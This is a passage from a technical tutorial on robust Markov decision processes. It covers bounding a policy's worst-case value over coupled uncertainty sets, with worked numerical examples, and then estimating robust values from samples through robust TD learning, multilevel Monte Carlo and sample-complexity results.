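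The machine's $B$ has rank one because its rows, $(-0.2, 0.2)$ and $(0.4, -0.4)$, are proportional. The return is therefore monotone in $\xi$, and the evaluator needs to check only the two ends of $\xi$'s range. With two shared parameters, the evaluator can minimise the return exactly over one for each grid value of the other.

### Bounds from both sides

With more parameters, the evaluator should start with the two bounds. For the machine starting in G, the hull gives a lower bound of 5.09 and the nominal model $\xi=0.5$ gives an upper bound of 7.19. The robust value is 7.03.

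The upper bound is easy to improve. The negative slope at $\xi=0.5$ says to raise $\xi$, and following it leads to $\xi=1$ and 7.03.

The evaluator can raise the lower bound by splitting the range of $\xi$ and computing a hull for each piece. On the piece from 0 to 0.5, the breakdown probability is at most 0.2 and the repair probability is at least 0.2, and the recursion gives 6.09. On the piece from 0.5 to 1, it gives 6.30. The worst allowed model is in one of the pieces, so the smaller number, 6.09, is a lower bound for the whole set. Four pieces raise the bound to 6.71, and eight raise it to 6.88. Once the pieces are small, halving them roughly halves the remaining gap.

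With eight pieces, the lower bounds for the first two are 7.13 and 7.07. Both are above the value of 7.03 at $\xi=1$, so the worst model can't be in either piece and neither needs further splitting.

Researchers who verify probabilistic programs and protocols call this method parameter lifting and trace it to a 2016 paper by Quatmann and colleagues. As *Finding an ε-close Variation of Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2023) describes it, the method first gives each state its own copy of every shared parameter, then replaces each copy with a choice among fixed values, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. The survey *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models* (2022) explains that the lowest and highest values are enough when the probabilities are monotone in each parameter.

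The number of pieces limits the method. Halving the range of each of 15 parameters makes 32,768 pieces, and doing the same with 20 parameters makes about a million. The survey reports that the method works very well with up to about 15 parameters, or when the links between states have little influence on the result.

One way to reduce the splitting is to use monotonicity. In the machine example, the slope of the return in $\xi$ has the same sign as $0.4\,d(B) - 0.2\,d(G)$, because the working state is always worth more than the broken one. Since $d(G)$ and $d(B)$ add up to 10, the slope is negative whenever $d(G)$ exceeds 6.67. For a start in G, $d(G)$ equals the return, and four pieces are enough to prove that the return is at least 6.71 under every allowed model. The return therefore falls over the whole range of $\xi$, so the worst case is exactly $\xi=1$ and no further splitting is needed.

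The other refinement, from *Generalized Parameter Lifting* (2025), keeps some of the links by merging successive transitions that depend on the same parameter before separating the states. In the gamble example, the hull gives $-0.083$ because the adversary can choose a different $p$ for each step. A merged step leads from the start directly to the three possible outcomes, with probabilities $1-p$, $p^2$ and $p(1-p)$ and the discounting of the steps it replaces. All the uncertainty is now in one state, where the adversary chooses a single $p$, so the recursion returns the true robust value, 0.073.

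### Unions of rectangular sets

Some coupled sets are unions of rectangular sets, and the evaluator can treat each member of the union separately. For example, if the lightning budget of Mannor and colleagues lets at most one of $n$ states deviate from its nominal row, the set is a union of $n$ rectangular sets, one for each state that might deviate, and $n$ robust evaluations give the exact answer. This works only for small budgets, because 100 states and a budget of 11 would require about $1.4\times10^{14}$ evaluations.

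Kumar and colleagues apply the same idea to a single L_p ball of radius $\beta$ around the whole transition table. In each model in the ball, the row for a state-action pair is at L_p distance $b_{s,a}$ from the corresponding row at the center, and the vector of these distances has L_p norm at most $\beta$. The ball is therefore the union of the rectangular sets whose radii $b_{s,a}$ satisfy this bound.

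There are infinitely many allocations, but for each one the worst model is the rank-one change $\bar P - b\,h^\top$ from the section on robust value functions. With $b$ averaged over the policy's actions and $m_b = (I-\gamma\bar P)^{-1}b$, as in that section, the loss in return is

$$\gamma\,\frac{(\bar d\cdot b)\,(h\cdot\bar v)}{1+\gamma\,h\cdot m_b},$$

which contains only nominal quantities besides $b$ and $h$. The direction $h$ has L_p norm at most 1, and its entries sum to zero.

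Maximising a ratio directly is awkward, so Kumar and colleagues search for the loss by bisection. The denominator is positive, so some choice of $b$ and $h$ achieves a loss of at least $\rho$ exactly when $F(\rho)\ge\rho$, where

$$F(\rho) = \gamma\,\max_b\;\sigma\big((\bar d\cdot b)\,\bar v - \rho\,m_b\big)$$

and $\sigma$ is the spread that belongs to the norm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the search starts with the interval from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$ and halves it in every round.

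In the machine example, an L2 ball of radius 0.283 around the nominal table allows 0.2 of probability to shift in one row, or 0.14 in each of the two rows. The search starts at $\rho = 5$, which is too high because $F(5) = 2.28$ is less than 5. Similarly, 2.5 is too high because $F(2.5) = 1.99$, and 1.25 is too low because $F(1.25) = 2.02$. The search converges to 1.99, so the robust value from G is $7.19 - 1.99 = 5.20$. The hull of this ball allows a shift of 0.2 in both rows at once, and its robust value is 4.38.

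### Which balls are easy

The difficulty of each round depends on $p$. *Non-rectangular Robust MDPs with Normed Uncertainty Sets* (Kumar, Gupta et al., 2025) presents the first polynomial-time evaluation algorithm for a global L1 ball.

The L1 case is easy because the function that $F$ maximises is convex in $b$, so its maximum is at a corner of the set of allocations. For L1, a corner puts the whole budget on one state-action pair. The worst model therefore changes a single row, moving $\beta/2$ of probability from one next state to another. For a deterministic policy with 100 states there are 990,000 such changes, and after one matrix inversion, the formula above evaluates each with a few arithmetic operations.

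With an L1 budget of 0.4 on the machine, the adversary can move a total of 0.2 of probability across the two rows. Raising the breakdown probability to 0.4 lowers the value from G to 5.61. Lowering the repair probability to 0.2 gives 6.09, and splitting the budget evenly between the rows gives 5.78. The robust value is the lowest of these, 5.61.

For L2 balls, the February 2025 preprint by Kumar and colleagues relies on an approximation. Each round has to maximise $\lVert E_\rho\,b\rVert_2$ over non-negative vectors $b$ of length at most $\beta$, with

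$$E_\rho = \gamma\Big(I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^\top\Big)\Big(\bar v\,\bar d^\top-\rho\,(I-\gamma\bar P)^{-1}\Big)H,$$

where $H$ averages over the policy's actions. Their spectral method computes the eigenvectors of $E_\rho^\top E_\rho$, sets the negative entries to zero, rescales the vectors and picks a good one. The squared result is at least half the true maximum, so the result itself is at least 71% of it. Any shortfall errs in the unsafe direction, because an $F$ that is too small makes the loss look smaller and the robust value higher.

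The approximation is unnecessary, because the condition that makes the maximisation hard, that $b$ be non-negative, can be dropped without changing the answer. If some entries of $b$ are negative, $\bar P - b\,h^\top$ is still in the L2 ball, since the size of the change doesn't depend on the signs. So these extra vectors can't produce a return below the robust value. Without the condition, $F(\rho)$ is $\beta$ times the largest singular value of $E_\rho$, which standard software computes accurately. Evaluation over an L2 ball therefore takes polynomial time if the ball contains only valid models. For such balls, this answers a question that the hardness proofs leave open.

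The preprint contains two errors that matter when implementing the method. The inequality in the bisection test is reversed in one lemma, though it is correct in the algorithm. The preprint also computes the spread by subtracting the mean for every $p$, which is correct only for L2. L1 requires subtracting the midpoint between the highest and lowest entries instead.

### How small the ball must be

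The rank-one formula is exact only if the ball contains no negative probabilities. When there are many next states, an L2 ball of radius $\beta$ can lower a single entry by almost $\beta$, so the radius can be at most slightly larger than the smallest nominal probability. If the nominal table contains a zero, every ball of positive radius includes negative probabilities.

Some of the plots in the preprint use 100 states and a radius of 0.1, ten times the average transition probability, so their uncertainty sets include transition tables with negative entries. The evaluator can check the model that the method outputs. If all its entries are non-negative, the policy's return under that model is an upper bound on the robust value.

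Kumar and colleagues gave four methods the same computing time on random problems with eight actions and different numbers of states. Bisection with the spectral step found much larger losses than randomly sampling models or rank-one changes. SLSQP, a general-purpose local optimiser, found slightly larger losses than bisection on average but sometimes stopped at a poor local solution.

On random matrices of dimension 1,000, the spectral step alone took 0.17 seconds and reached a value of 51.6, while a numerical optimiser took 314 seconds and reached 54.3. Because their entries are independent random numbers, these matrices lack the structure that lets an evaluator drop the sign condition on $b$.

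The authors suggest covering other sets with many small balls and evaluating each one, but warn that this may take too many balls to be practical. For KL balls, they leave the corresponding matrix inversion to future work.

### Searching a general convex set

For other convex sets, Li and colleagues give two search methods based on the slope formula above, with one slope for each shared parameter. Their paper minimises costs, so the signs here are reversed.

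Projected Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random noise. The evaluator repeats the update

$$\xi \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}\Big[\xi - \eta\,\nabla J(\xi) + \sqrt{2\eta/\theta}\;w\Big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $w$ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, and the projection returns the result to the allowed set. A larger $\theta$ means less noise. The noise lets the search leave a local minimum. In the long run, for small steps, it visits parameters with a frequency roughly proportional to $e^{-\theta J(\xi)}$, which concentrates on the global minima as $\theta$ grows.

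This method has a global guarantee that, after enough steps, the expected return of the model it finds is within $\varepsilon$ of the robust value. But the number of steps sufficient for this grows exponentially with the number of parameters and faster than $1/\varepsilon^4$, so guaranteeing ten times the accuracy can require more than 10,000 times as many steps. The guarantee also bounds only the average error, so to guarantee an error within 0.1 with 95% probability, the evaluator needs an expected error of 0.005.

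The second method, conservative policy iteration, is deterministic. In each round, the evaluator linearises the return around the current model, minimises this approximation over the uncertainty set, and moves the model part of the way towards the minimiser. The search stops when the predicted decrease in the return is at most $\varepsilon$. This takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, but the method can stop at a local minimum.

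The error bound for this method depends on how far the set is from rectangular. Li and colleagues measure this by how much lower the linear approximation can go over the hull than over the set itself. Call the largest such difference $\delta_U$, and let $\delta_d$ be the largest ratio between the discounted visits to a state under two models in the hull. If the system can reach every state from every other under all models in the hull, the final return exceeds the robust value by at most

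$$\delta_d\,(2\varepsilon+\delta_U).$$

For a rectangular set, $\delta_U = 0$ and the method finds the global minimum. For the machine from G, $\delta_d = 3.98$ and $\delta_U = 2.37$, so the bound is 9.4, which exceeds the machine's value. The proof begins by replacing the robust value with the hull's value, so the bound is always at least as large as the gap between the return found and the hull bound. That gap is 1.94 here, and the evaluator can compute it directly.

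### Experiments with the search methods

Li and colleagues compared the Langevin method with conservative policy iteration on a grid of 25 cells, where an agent moves at random between a goal cell with cost 0 and a bad cell with cost 10. All other cells cost 0.2 per step, and the discount factor is 0.9. With a rectangular set, the methods agreed. The coupled set was an ellipsoid with 2,400 free parameters. For radii up to about 1, the Langevin method found worse models than conservative policy iteration, which suggests that conservative policy iteration stopped at local optima. On grids of four cells, the difference reached 80%. At larger radii the results matched again, because the ellipsoid then covers nearly all possible models and is therefore nearly rectangular.

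| Run time in seconds | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.1 | Radius 1 | Radius 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Langevin dynamics | 358 | 310 | 429 | 371 |
| Conservative policy iteration | 499 | 851 | 949 | 1,950 |

The Langevin runs had only 100 steps, far fewer than the theory requires for 2,400 parameters, so the global guarantee doesn't cover these results. In reward terms, the results are upper bounds on the robust value, but the experiment doesn't show how close they are to it. Each step also took three to four seconds, which is slow for a problem with 25 states.

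On s-rectangular sets, conservative policy iteration was faster than an earlier projected gradient method. It took 28 seconds with 100 states, compared with 51 for the gradient method, and 1,120 seconds with 400 states, compared with 5,328. The gradient method used a heuristic stopping rule because its theoretical step count exceeded $10^{18}$ even for the smallest problem. The two methods' values differed by at most 2.5%.

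### Linear decision rules

Search methods improve only the upper bound. Wiesemann and colleagues developed an approximation that, for a fixed policy, gives a lower bound better than the hull's. Let $P_\xi$ be the model for parameters $\xi$, and suppose a function $u(\xi)$ assigns a value vector to every allowed $\xi$ and satisfies

$$u(\xi) \le r + \gamma P_\xi\,u(\xi) \qquad\text{for all } \xi.$$

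By the comparison argument used for rectangular sets, $u(\xi)$ is then at most the true value vector at $\xi$, so the minimum of $\mu^\top u(\xi)$ over $\xi$ is a lower bound on the robust value. The evaluator chooses $u$ to maximise this bound. Setting $u$ to the true value function would make the bound exact, but searching over all functions is as hard as the original problem. A linear decision rule restricts the search to functions of the form $u(\xi) = u_0 + U\xi$. If the transition probabilities are linear in $\xi$, the condition on $u$ is then quadratic in $\xi$, and semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimisation, can enforce it for every $\xi$ in an ellipsoid.

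The hull is the special case in which $u$ does not depend on $\xi$. For the machine, the hull gives 5.09 and the best linear rule gives 6.81, while the true value is 7.03. If $\xi$ ranges only from 0.4 to 0.6, the linear rule gives the exact value, 7.15, and the hull gives 6.82.

Linear rules also combine well with splitting. With two pieces, they raise the machine's lower bound to 7.02, and with four the bound is exact. The hull would need about 90 pieces to match the two-piece bound.

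Li and colleagues describe these linear rules as accurate only for small sets, and their experiment on the ten-state machine replacement problem supports this indirectly. They computed policies with the linear rules and with the Langevin method, then compared the policies' costs under the true model, where the best possible cost is 5.98. With five unknown parameters, the costs were within 1% of each other. With 25 unknown parameters and 500 observations, the policies based on linear rules cost between 13.4 and 19.3, and those based on the Langevin method cost between 6.5 and 8.4. With 5,000 observations, both kinds cost between 6.2 and 6.7. The Langevin method averaged 179 seconds in total, while the linear rules averaged 351 seconds in the solver alone.

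These costs also depend on how each approach chooses a policy, so they don't measure evaluation error alone. For a fixed policy, a loose linear rule still gives a valid lower bound.

### Long-run average reward

For a system that runs indefinitely, the evaluator may care about the average reward per step instead of a discounted sum. If the system can reach every state from every other, this average doesn't depend on the starting state. For the machine it is 0.67 under every $\xi$, so the conflict between the two starting states disappears. The hull still gives 0.4.

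Wang and Si (2026) study the best policy rather than a fixed one. They assume that the adversary commits to one model and that, under every model, some policy can take the system from any state to any other. They prove that the best worst-case average reward equals the lowest optimal average reward of any model in the set. A policy can achieve this by learning from experience, so not knowing the model in advance does not reduce its long-run average.

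A fixed stationary policy can't learn, so its robust average may be much lower than that of a policy that can. In an example by Grand-Clément, the system alternates between a start state and either a good state with reward 1 or a bad state with reward 0. One action leads to the good state with probability $p$, and the other with probability $1-p$. Suppose $p$ is known only to be either 0 or 1. The best average in each model is 0.5, but a stationary policy can guarantee only 0.25, by choosing each action with equal probability. A learning policy can try one action, see where it leads, and then average 0.5 from then on. The value that Wang and Si characterise is therefore an upper bound for a fixed policy, and the gap between that value and the policy's robust average is what the policy loses by not adapting.

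Evaluating a fixed policy again requires searching for the worst model. *Provable Policy Gradient for Robust Average-Reward MDPs Beyond Rectangularity*, by Wang, Zha and colleagues, gives a gradient method for coupled uncertainty sets. According to Wang and Si, its analysis covers both the search for the worst model and the policy updates, for processes whose long-run average does not depend on the starting state. Wang and Si also cite work by Satheesh and colleagues that converts average-reward problems into discounted ones with an added entropy term, so that standard gradient methods apply.

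The long-run average does not reflect early performance. Wang and Si show that a policy with the best possible long-run average can perform arbitrarily badly over a finite period. The effect is milder for the machine, where starting in B gives the same average as starting in G but a discounted value more than 2 lower. If early losses matter, the evaluator should also compute a discounted value.

### Signs that an answer is wrong

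A local search for the minimum expected return can give different answers depending on where it starts. Suppose a system earns a reward of 4 if it passes two gates, which open independently with probabilities $\xi$ and $1-\xi$, and a separate reward of 0.5 with probability $\xi$. Its expected return is $4\xi(1-\xi)+0.5\,\xi$. A search that starts above about $\xi = 0.56$ ends at $\xi=1$, where the return is 0.5, while one that starts below ends at $\xi=0$, where the return is 0, the true minimum.

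In this example, ten random starts have about a 0.03% chance of all missing the true minimum. In a set with hundreds of parameters, the starts that lead to the worst model may be so rare that every run returns the same wrong answer. Agreement between runs is therefore weaker evidence than a matching lower bound. In the gate example, no reward is negative, so 0 is a lower bound and confirms the result of the second search.

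A wide gap between the bounds leaves the policy's worst-case value uncertain. The evaluator already compares the rows of the hull's worst model to check whether one allowed model contains them all, and the same comparison shows which parameters to split. If there are many, it makes sense to start with those that take conflicting values in frequently visited states.

If the upper bound is below the lower bound, the calculation contains a mistake. Likely causes are a reversed sign in a problem stated in costs, a model outside the uncertainty set, and an L_p ball that contains negative probabilities. A Langevin search that still finds new lowest values near the end of its run needs more steps.

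If the gap remains when computing time runs out, the evaluator should report both numbers, though only the lower one supports a guarantee about the policy.

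## Estimating a robust value from samples

All the methods so far assume that the nominal transition probabilities are known. Often the evaluator has only a simulator that returns a random next state for a chosen state and action, or a log of past transitions. The uncertainty set is then built around probabilities that the evaluator can only estimate from samples. This makes evaluation harder even for rectangular sets, whose one-state problems can be solved exactly when the nominal probabilities are known.

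Here the radius covers the gap between the simulator and the real system, and more simulated data does not narrow that gap. When the evaluator built the uncertainty set from data, the radius covered estimation error and shrank as the data grew.

### One next state per update

Temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1988, evaluates a policy under one model without building a transition table. After each observed move from $s$ to $s'$, the evaluator nudges the current estimate by a small step $\eta$:

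$$v(s) \leftarrow v(s) + \eta\,\big(r(s) + \gamma\,v(s') - v(s)\big).$$

A single observed $v(s')$ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the expected next-state value. As the step sizes shrink, the noise averages out and $v$ converges to the solution of $v = r + \gamma P v$.

Robust TD replaces $v(s')$ with an estimate of the worst-case expectation $w_s(v)$. The robust Bellman operator is still a contraction, so the usual convergence analysis still applies when values are stored in a table, as *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) explains. But averaging over updates removes only noise, so if the estimate of $w_s(v)$ is wrong on average, the method converges to the wrong value.

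In the earlier example, the next states are worth 10, 6 and 2, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the L1 ball has radius 0.4. The worst-case expectation is 5.6. Suppose the evaluator sees one next state, treats it as certain, and lets the adversary move 0.2 of probability to the worst state. The estimate is 8.4 after seeing the 10, 5.2 after the 6, and 2 after the 2. Weighted by the probabilities of the next states, these estimates average 6.16, which is higher than the correct value of 5.6.

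The effect is worse with a KL ball. Papers on robust learning mostly use the version with the divergence's arguments swapped, which rules out next states missing from the data. The ball around a single observed next state then contains only that state, so the adversary can't change anything. The estimates average 7.2, the plain expectation, while the true worst case at radius 0.05 is 6.19. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows that the same thing happens for a family of divergences that includes chi-square.

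In the machine example with independent ranges, one-sample L1 updates behave on average as if the breakdown probability were 0.28 and the repair probability 0.32, instead of the worst-case 0.3 and 0.2. TD learning with these updates therefore converges to $(6.06, 4.50)$ rather than the robust value, $(5.09, 3.27)$.

### Why the error is always optimistic

Fix the next-state values and let $w(\bar p)$ be the lowest expectation over the ball around the row $\bar p$. Take two rows $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ whose worst distributions are $q_1$ and $q_2$. The usual distance measures (norms, KL in both versions, chi-square) are jointly convex, which means that the distance between two mixtures is at most the same mixture of the distances. So $\lambda q_1 + (1-\lambda)q_2$ lies in the ball around $\lambda\bar p_1 + (1-\lambda)\bar p_2$, and

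$$w\big(\lambda\bar p_1 + (1-\lambda)\bar p_2\big) \;\le\; \lambda\,w(\bar p_1) + (1-\lambda)\,w(\bar p_2).$$

The function $w$ is therefore convex. The observed frequencies $\hat p$ from $n$ samples average to $\bar p$, so Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,w(\hat p) \;\ge\; w(\bar p).$$

For every sample size, the estimate is on average at least as high as the true robust value. This is unsafe because it can make the policy's worst case look better than it is.

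For these balls, no function of the single next state gives an unbiased estimate of the worst case. A row that always leads to the state worth 10 has a worst case of 8.4, and a row that always leads to the state worth 2 has a worst case of 2. An unbiased function must therefore return 8.4 and 2 for those next states. If a row leads to the two states with equal probability, that function averages 5.2, but the true worst case is 4.4. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, uses a similar argument to rule out every unbiased one-sample estimate for these balls.

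### Larger batches

If the evaluator can draw several next states from the same state-action pair, the bias falls. In the example, two samples per update give an average of 5.83, four give 5.65 and eight give 5.61. The average never rises as the sample size grows, because $w$ is convex and the frequencies from $n+1$ samples are the average of the frequencies obtained by leaving out one sample at a time.

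Wang proves that for L1 balls the bias is at most the gap between the highest and lowest next-state value divided by $2\sqrt n$, however many next states there are. The proof writes the worst case in terms of tail probabilities. With $\rho$ equal to half the L1 radius,

$$w = v_{\min} + \int_0^{v_{\max}-v_{\min}} \max\big(\Pr[v(s') - v_{\min} > \tau] - \rho,\;0\big)\,d\tau.$$

In the example this is $2 + 4\times0.6 + 4\times0.3 = 5.6$. The estimate of each tail probability is the mean of $n$ yes-or-no observations, so its average error is at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$. Integrating this over the range of values gives the bound.

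The bias often shrinks much faster, but not always. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise 2. An adversary that can move 0.2 of the probability brings the expectation down to 2. About half the time, the observed frequency of the 10 exceeds 0.2 and the estimate is above 2, but the estimate can never fall below 2. With 100 samples the bias is about 0.13. For small KL balls, *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) gives a bound that shrinks faster, in proportion to $1/n$, but its constant grows with the inverse cube of the smallest transition probability.

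A bias of $b$ in every update of a recursion shifts the final value by up to $\gamma b/(1-\gamma)$, or $9b$ at $\gamma = 0.9$. The simplest remedy is to sample every state-action pair many times, store the observed frequencies and run the exact one-state algorithms on them. Other remedies avoid storing a model or need fewer samples per update.

### Sets for which one sample is enough

The bias disappears if the worst case is linear in the nominal row. The standard example is the contamination set, in which the system follows the nominal row with probability $1-\rho$ and does anything at all with probability $\rho$. The adversary uses its share to go to the worst state, so

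$$w = (1-\rho)\,\bar p\cdot v + \rho\,\min_s v(s).$$

The estimate $(1-\rho)\,v(s') + \rho \min_s v(s)$ is unbiased and needs only one sampled next state. With $\rho = 0.2$, the worst-case value is $0.8\times7.2 + 0.2\times2 = 6.16$. One-sample L1 updates gave the same number because the L1 ball and the contamination set are identical around a single observed state. The faulty L1 method therefore correctly evaluates the policy for the smaller contamination set, and an evaluator who is content with that set can keep the method.

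Another linear case is a set made up of the nominal row plus a perturbation $u$, where the allowed perturbations do not depend on the nominal row. Then $w = \bar p\cdot v + \min_u u\cdot v$. The second term does not depend on the sampled next state, so robust TD is ordinary TD with a calculated shift. *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Finance* (Ma and Huang, 2025) uses such sets for trading, where a large buy order pushes prices up and errors have a known direction. Its sets contain the perturbations whose distances to several chosen points add up to at most a given bound.

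For the L1 ball in the example, the shift is $-1.6$ and the one-sample estimates are 8.4, 4.4 and 0.4. The last is lower than the value of any next state, but the average is exactly 5.6. The formula assumes that every perturbed row is a valid distribution. If a row has entries too small for the adversary to take 0.2 from, the shift is too large and the estimate too low. So the bias of the one-sample L1 method comes entirely from the constraint that probabilities can't be negative, which restricts the adversary far more around a single observed state than around the true row.

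### Learning the adversary's threshold

When the worst case is not linear, a dual formula can often move the nonlinearity out of the expectation. For the L1 ball, with $c$ between 0 and $v_{\max}-v_{\min}$, the formula is

$$w = v_{\min} + \max_{c}\;\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[\min(v(s') - v_{\min},\,c)\big] - \rho\,c\Big).$$

For a fixed threshold $c$, a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the expression in large brackets. The bias came from maximising over $c$ separately for every sample. To avoid this, the evaluator stores a threshold for each state-action pair and learns it alongside the values. After each observation, it raises $c$ by a small step times $1-\rho$ if $v(s') - v_{\min}$ exceeded $c$, and otherwise lowers $c$ by the step times $\rho$. In the example, $c$ rises to its maximum of 8, where the expression equals 5.6.

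A wrong threshold makes the estimate too low. At $c = 4$, for example, the estimate averages 4.4. So this method, unlike the plug-in estimate, is conservative while it is learning. The threshold has to adapt faster than the values it depends on, or it lags behind them.

Chi-square balls need one more step. Their dual formula is

$$w = \max_{x}\;\Big(x - \sqrt{1+\beta}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x - v(s'),0)^2\big]}\Big),$$

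and the expectation sits inside a square root. One sample gives an unbiased estimate of the expectation but not of its root. Liang and colleagues handle this with three speeds: the fastest updates track the moments, slower ones adjust $x$, and the slowest change the values. They prove convergence in the limit, without a rate.

Mandal, Murthy and Srikant (2025), in *Finite-Time Convergence of Single-Trajectory Chi-Square Robust Q-Learning*, remove the root with the identity $\sqrt z = \min_{u>0}\,(z/(2u) + u/2)$. This gives

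$$w = \max_{x,\;u>0}\;\Big(x - \tfrac{\sqrt{1+\beta}}{2}\Big(\tfrac{1}{u}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(x-v(s'),0)^2\big] + u\Big)\Big),$$

which is linear in the expectation. For the example with radius 0.1, the maximum is 6.21, at $x = 17.1$ and $u = 10.4$. Because $u$ appears in a denominator, the algorithm keeps it above a small floor $\ell$. That lowers the estimate by at most $\sqrt{1+\beta}\,\ell/2$, about 0.005 for a floor of 0.01, and again the error is on the safe side.

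For small radii, a method that takes less computation approximates the worst case using only the mean and standard deviation of the next-state value. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) bounds the resulting error by a multiple of the radius. In the KL example, the mean minus $\sqrt{2\beta}$ standard deviations is 6.21, and the exact worst-case value is 6.19.

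### Multilevel Monte Carlo

With a simulator, the evaluator can also remove the bias by estimating it. Let $W_n$ be the average plug-in estimate from $n$ samples. The true worst case is the limit of $W_n$, which equals $W_1$ plus all the corrections $W_2 - W_1$, $W_4 - W_2$, $W_8 - W_4$ and so on. Multilevel Monte Carlo estimates this infinite sum by computing one randomly chosen correction per update:

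1. Draw a random level $N$ from $0, 1, 2, \dots$, where level $k$ has probability $p_k$.
2. Draw $2^{N+1}$ next states from the same state-action pair.
3. Compute the plug-in estimate from all of them, and subtract the average of the two plug-in estimates from the two halves.
4. Divide this difference by $p_N$ and add it to the plug-in estimate from a single next state.

Given $N$, the difference in step 3 has expected value $W_{2^{N+1}} - W_{2^N}$. Dividing by $p_N$ compensates for the probability of drawing level $N$, so the total is unbiased. The base in step 4 has to be the one-sample estimate, because adding the correction to the full-batch estimate would count part of the correction twice.

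If each level is half as likely as the one before, every level adds one sample to the expected count, so with infinitely many levels the expected count is infinite. An early method had this flaw, and *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) fixed it for KL balls by choosing probabilities that make the expected count finite. If each level is 0.4 times as likely as the one before, an update takes six samples on average. Each correction is divided by the probability of its level, so when high levels are rarer, the corrections must shrink faster to keep the variance finite. They do in smooth cases, but may not for L1 balls, as in the case where the adversary can move exactly the probability of the better state.

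Truncation solves this problem but introduces a small bias. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025) halve the probability from each level to the next and replace any level above $N_{\max}$ with $N_{\max}$. The expected number of samples is exactly $N_{\max}+2$, and the corrections add up to $W_n$ with $n = 2^{N_{\max}+1}$. In the example, $N_{\max} = 2$ gives an average of 5.61, the same as a batch of eight, with an expected four samples. With $N_{\max} = 10$, the bias equals that of a batch of 2,048, with an expected twelve samples.

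This comes with higher variance, which grows linearly with $N_{\max}$ in the bound by Xu and colleagues. Their bound on the bias for L1 balls is $6\,(1+1/\rho)\,2^{-N_{\max}/2}$ times the range of the values. In the example with $N_{\max}=10$, this bound is 9, which is too large to be useful for values between 2 and 10. Wang's bound also applies, because the average is the same as for a plain batch, and it gives 0.09. *Model-Free Robust Reinforcement Learning with Sample Complexity Analysis* (2024) covers the discounted version of the truncated method, which has the same tradeoff between bias and variance.

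All multilevel methods must sample the same state-action pair repeatedly for each update. A log of a single trajectory doesn't allow that, so auxiliary-variable methods are the right choice for such data.

### Estimating a long-run average

Xu and colleagues' estimator evaluates a fixed policy by its average reward per step, over an (s,a)-rectangular set. The equation to solve is $v(s) = r(s) - g + w_s(v)$, where $g$ is the robust average reward and $v$ gives the relative values of the states. The algorithm first estimates $v$ with robust TD, subtracting the value of one reference state after every round to keep the values from drifting. It then holds $v$ fixed and averages $r(s) + w_s(v) - v(s)$ over states and samples to estimate $g$.

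Estimating either quantity to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on $\varepsilon$ as in ordinary evaluation. This was the first finite-sample guarantee for the problem. The truncation bias has to shrink in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so halving $\varepsilon$ adds about four levels, and four samples on average, to each estimate.

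Without a discount factor to make the update a contraction, the proof relies on the span, the gap between the highest and lowest entries of a vector, shrinking by a fixed factor in every update. Xu and colleagues assume only that, under every allowed model, the system can get from any state to any other and does not move in a fixed cycle. This assumption does not guarantee that the span itself shrinks in every update. For example, suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 always leads to state 3, and state 3 leads to 1 or 2 with equal probability. The values $(0.5, 1, 0)$ have span 1, and so do the expected next-state values $(1, 0, 0.75)$.

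The proof works if any two states share a possible next state under every allowed model, as in the machine example, where the factor is at most 0.7. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* describes an analysis of the same problem that uses "a suitable seminorm" instead of the span, so the result probably holds in general with a different constant.

*Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler method to estimate the best policy's average reward. It estimates each transition row from $n$ samples, solves a robust discounted problem with $\gamma = 1 - 1/\sqrt n$, and multiplies the resulting value by $1-\gamma$. With 10,000 samples per row, the discount factor is 0.99.

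### When robustness costs extra samples

With rewards between 0 and 1, $S$ states and $A$ actions, learning a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best under one known-to-be-correct simulator takes on the order of

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples, as *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports. The sharpest comparison for KL sets comes from Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, a paper of November 2026. It uses the swapped KL ball, and its bounds depend on $p_{\min}$, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model.

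If the radius $\beta$ is below both $(1-\gamma)^2$ and $p_{\min}$, robustness costs nothing extra. Once $\beta$ reaches $1-\gamma$, it provably does. The number of samples must then be larger than the standard one by a factor of at least

$$\max\Big(1,\;\frac{\beta e^{\beta}}{1-\gamma},\;\frac{\beta^2(1-\gamma)}{p_{\min}}\Big),$$

up to constants and logarithms. At $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 0.5$ the second term is about 8. If the rarest transition has probability 0.001, the third is 25. The adversary in a KL ball can make a rare, bad next state many times more likely, so the learner has to see that state often enough to know how rare it is.

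At very large radii the problem becomes easy again. Once $\beta \ge \log(1/p_{\min})$, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst next state that can occur. The learner then only needs to see each next state once, which takes about $SA/p_{\min}$ samples whatever the target accuracy. In the three-outcome example, this threshold is 1.61.

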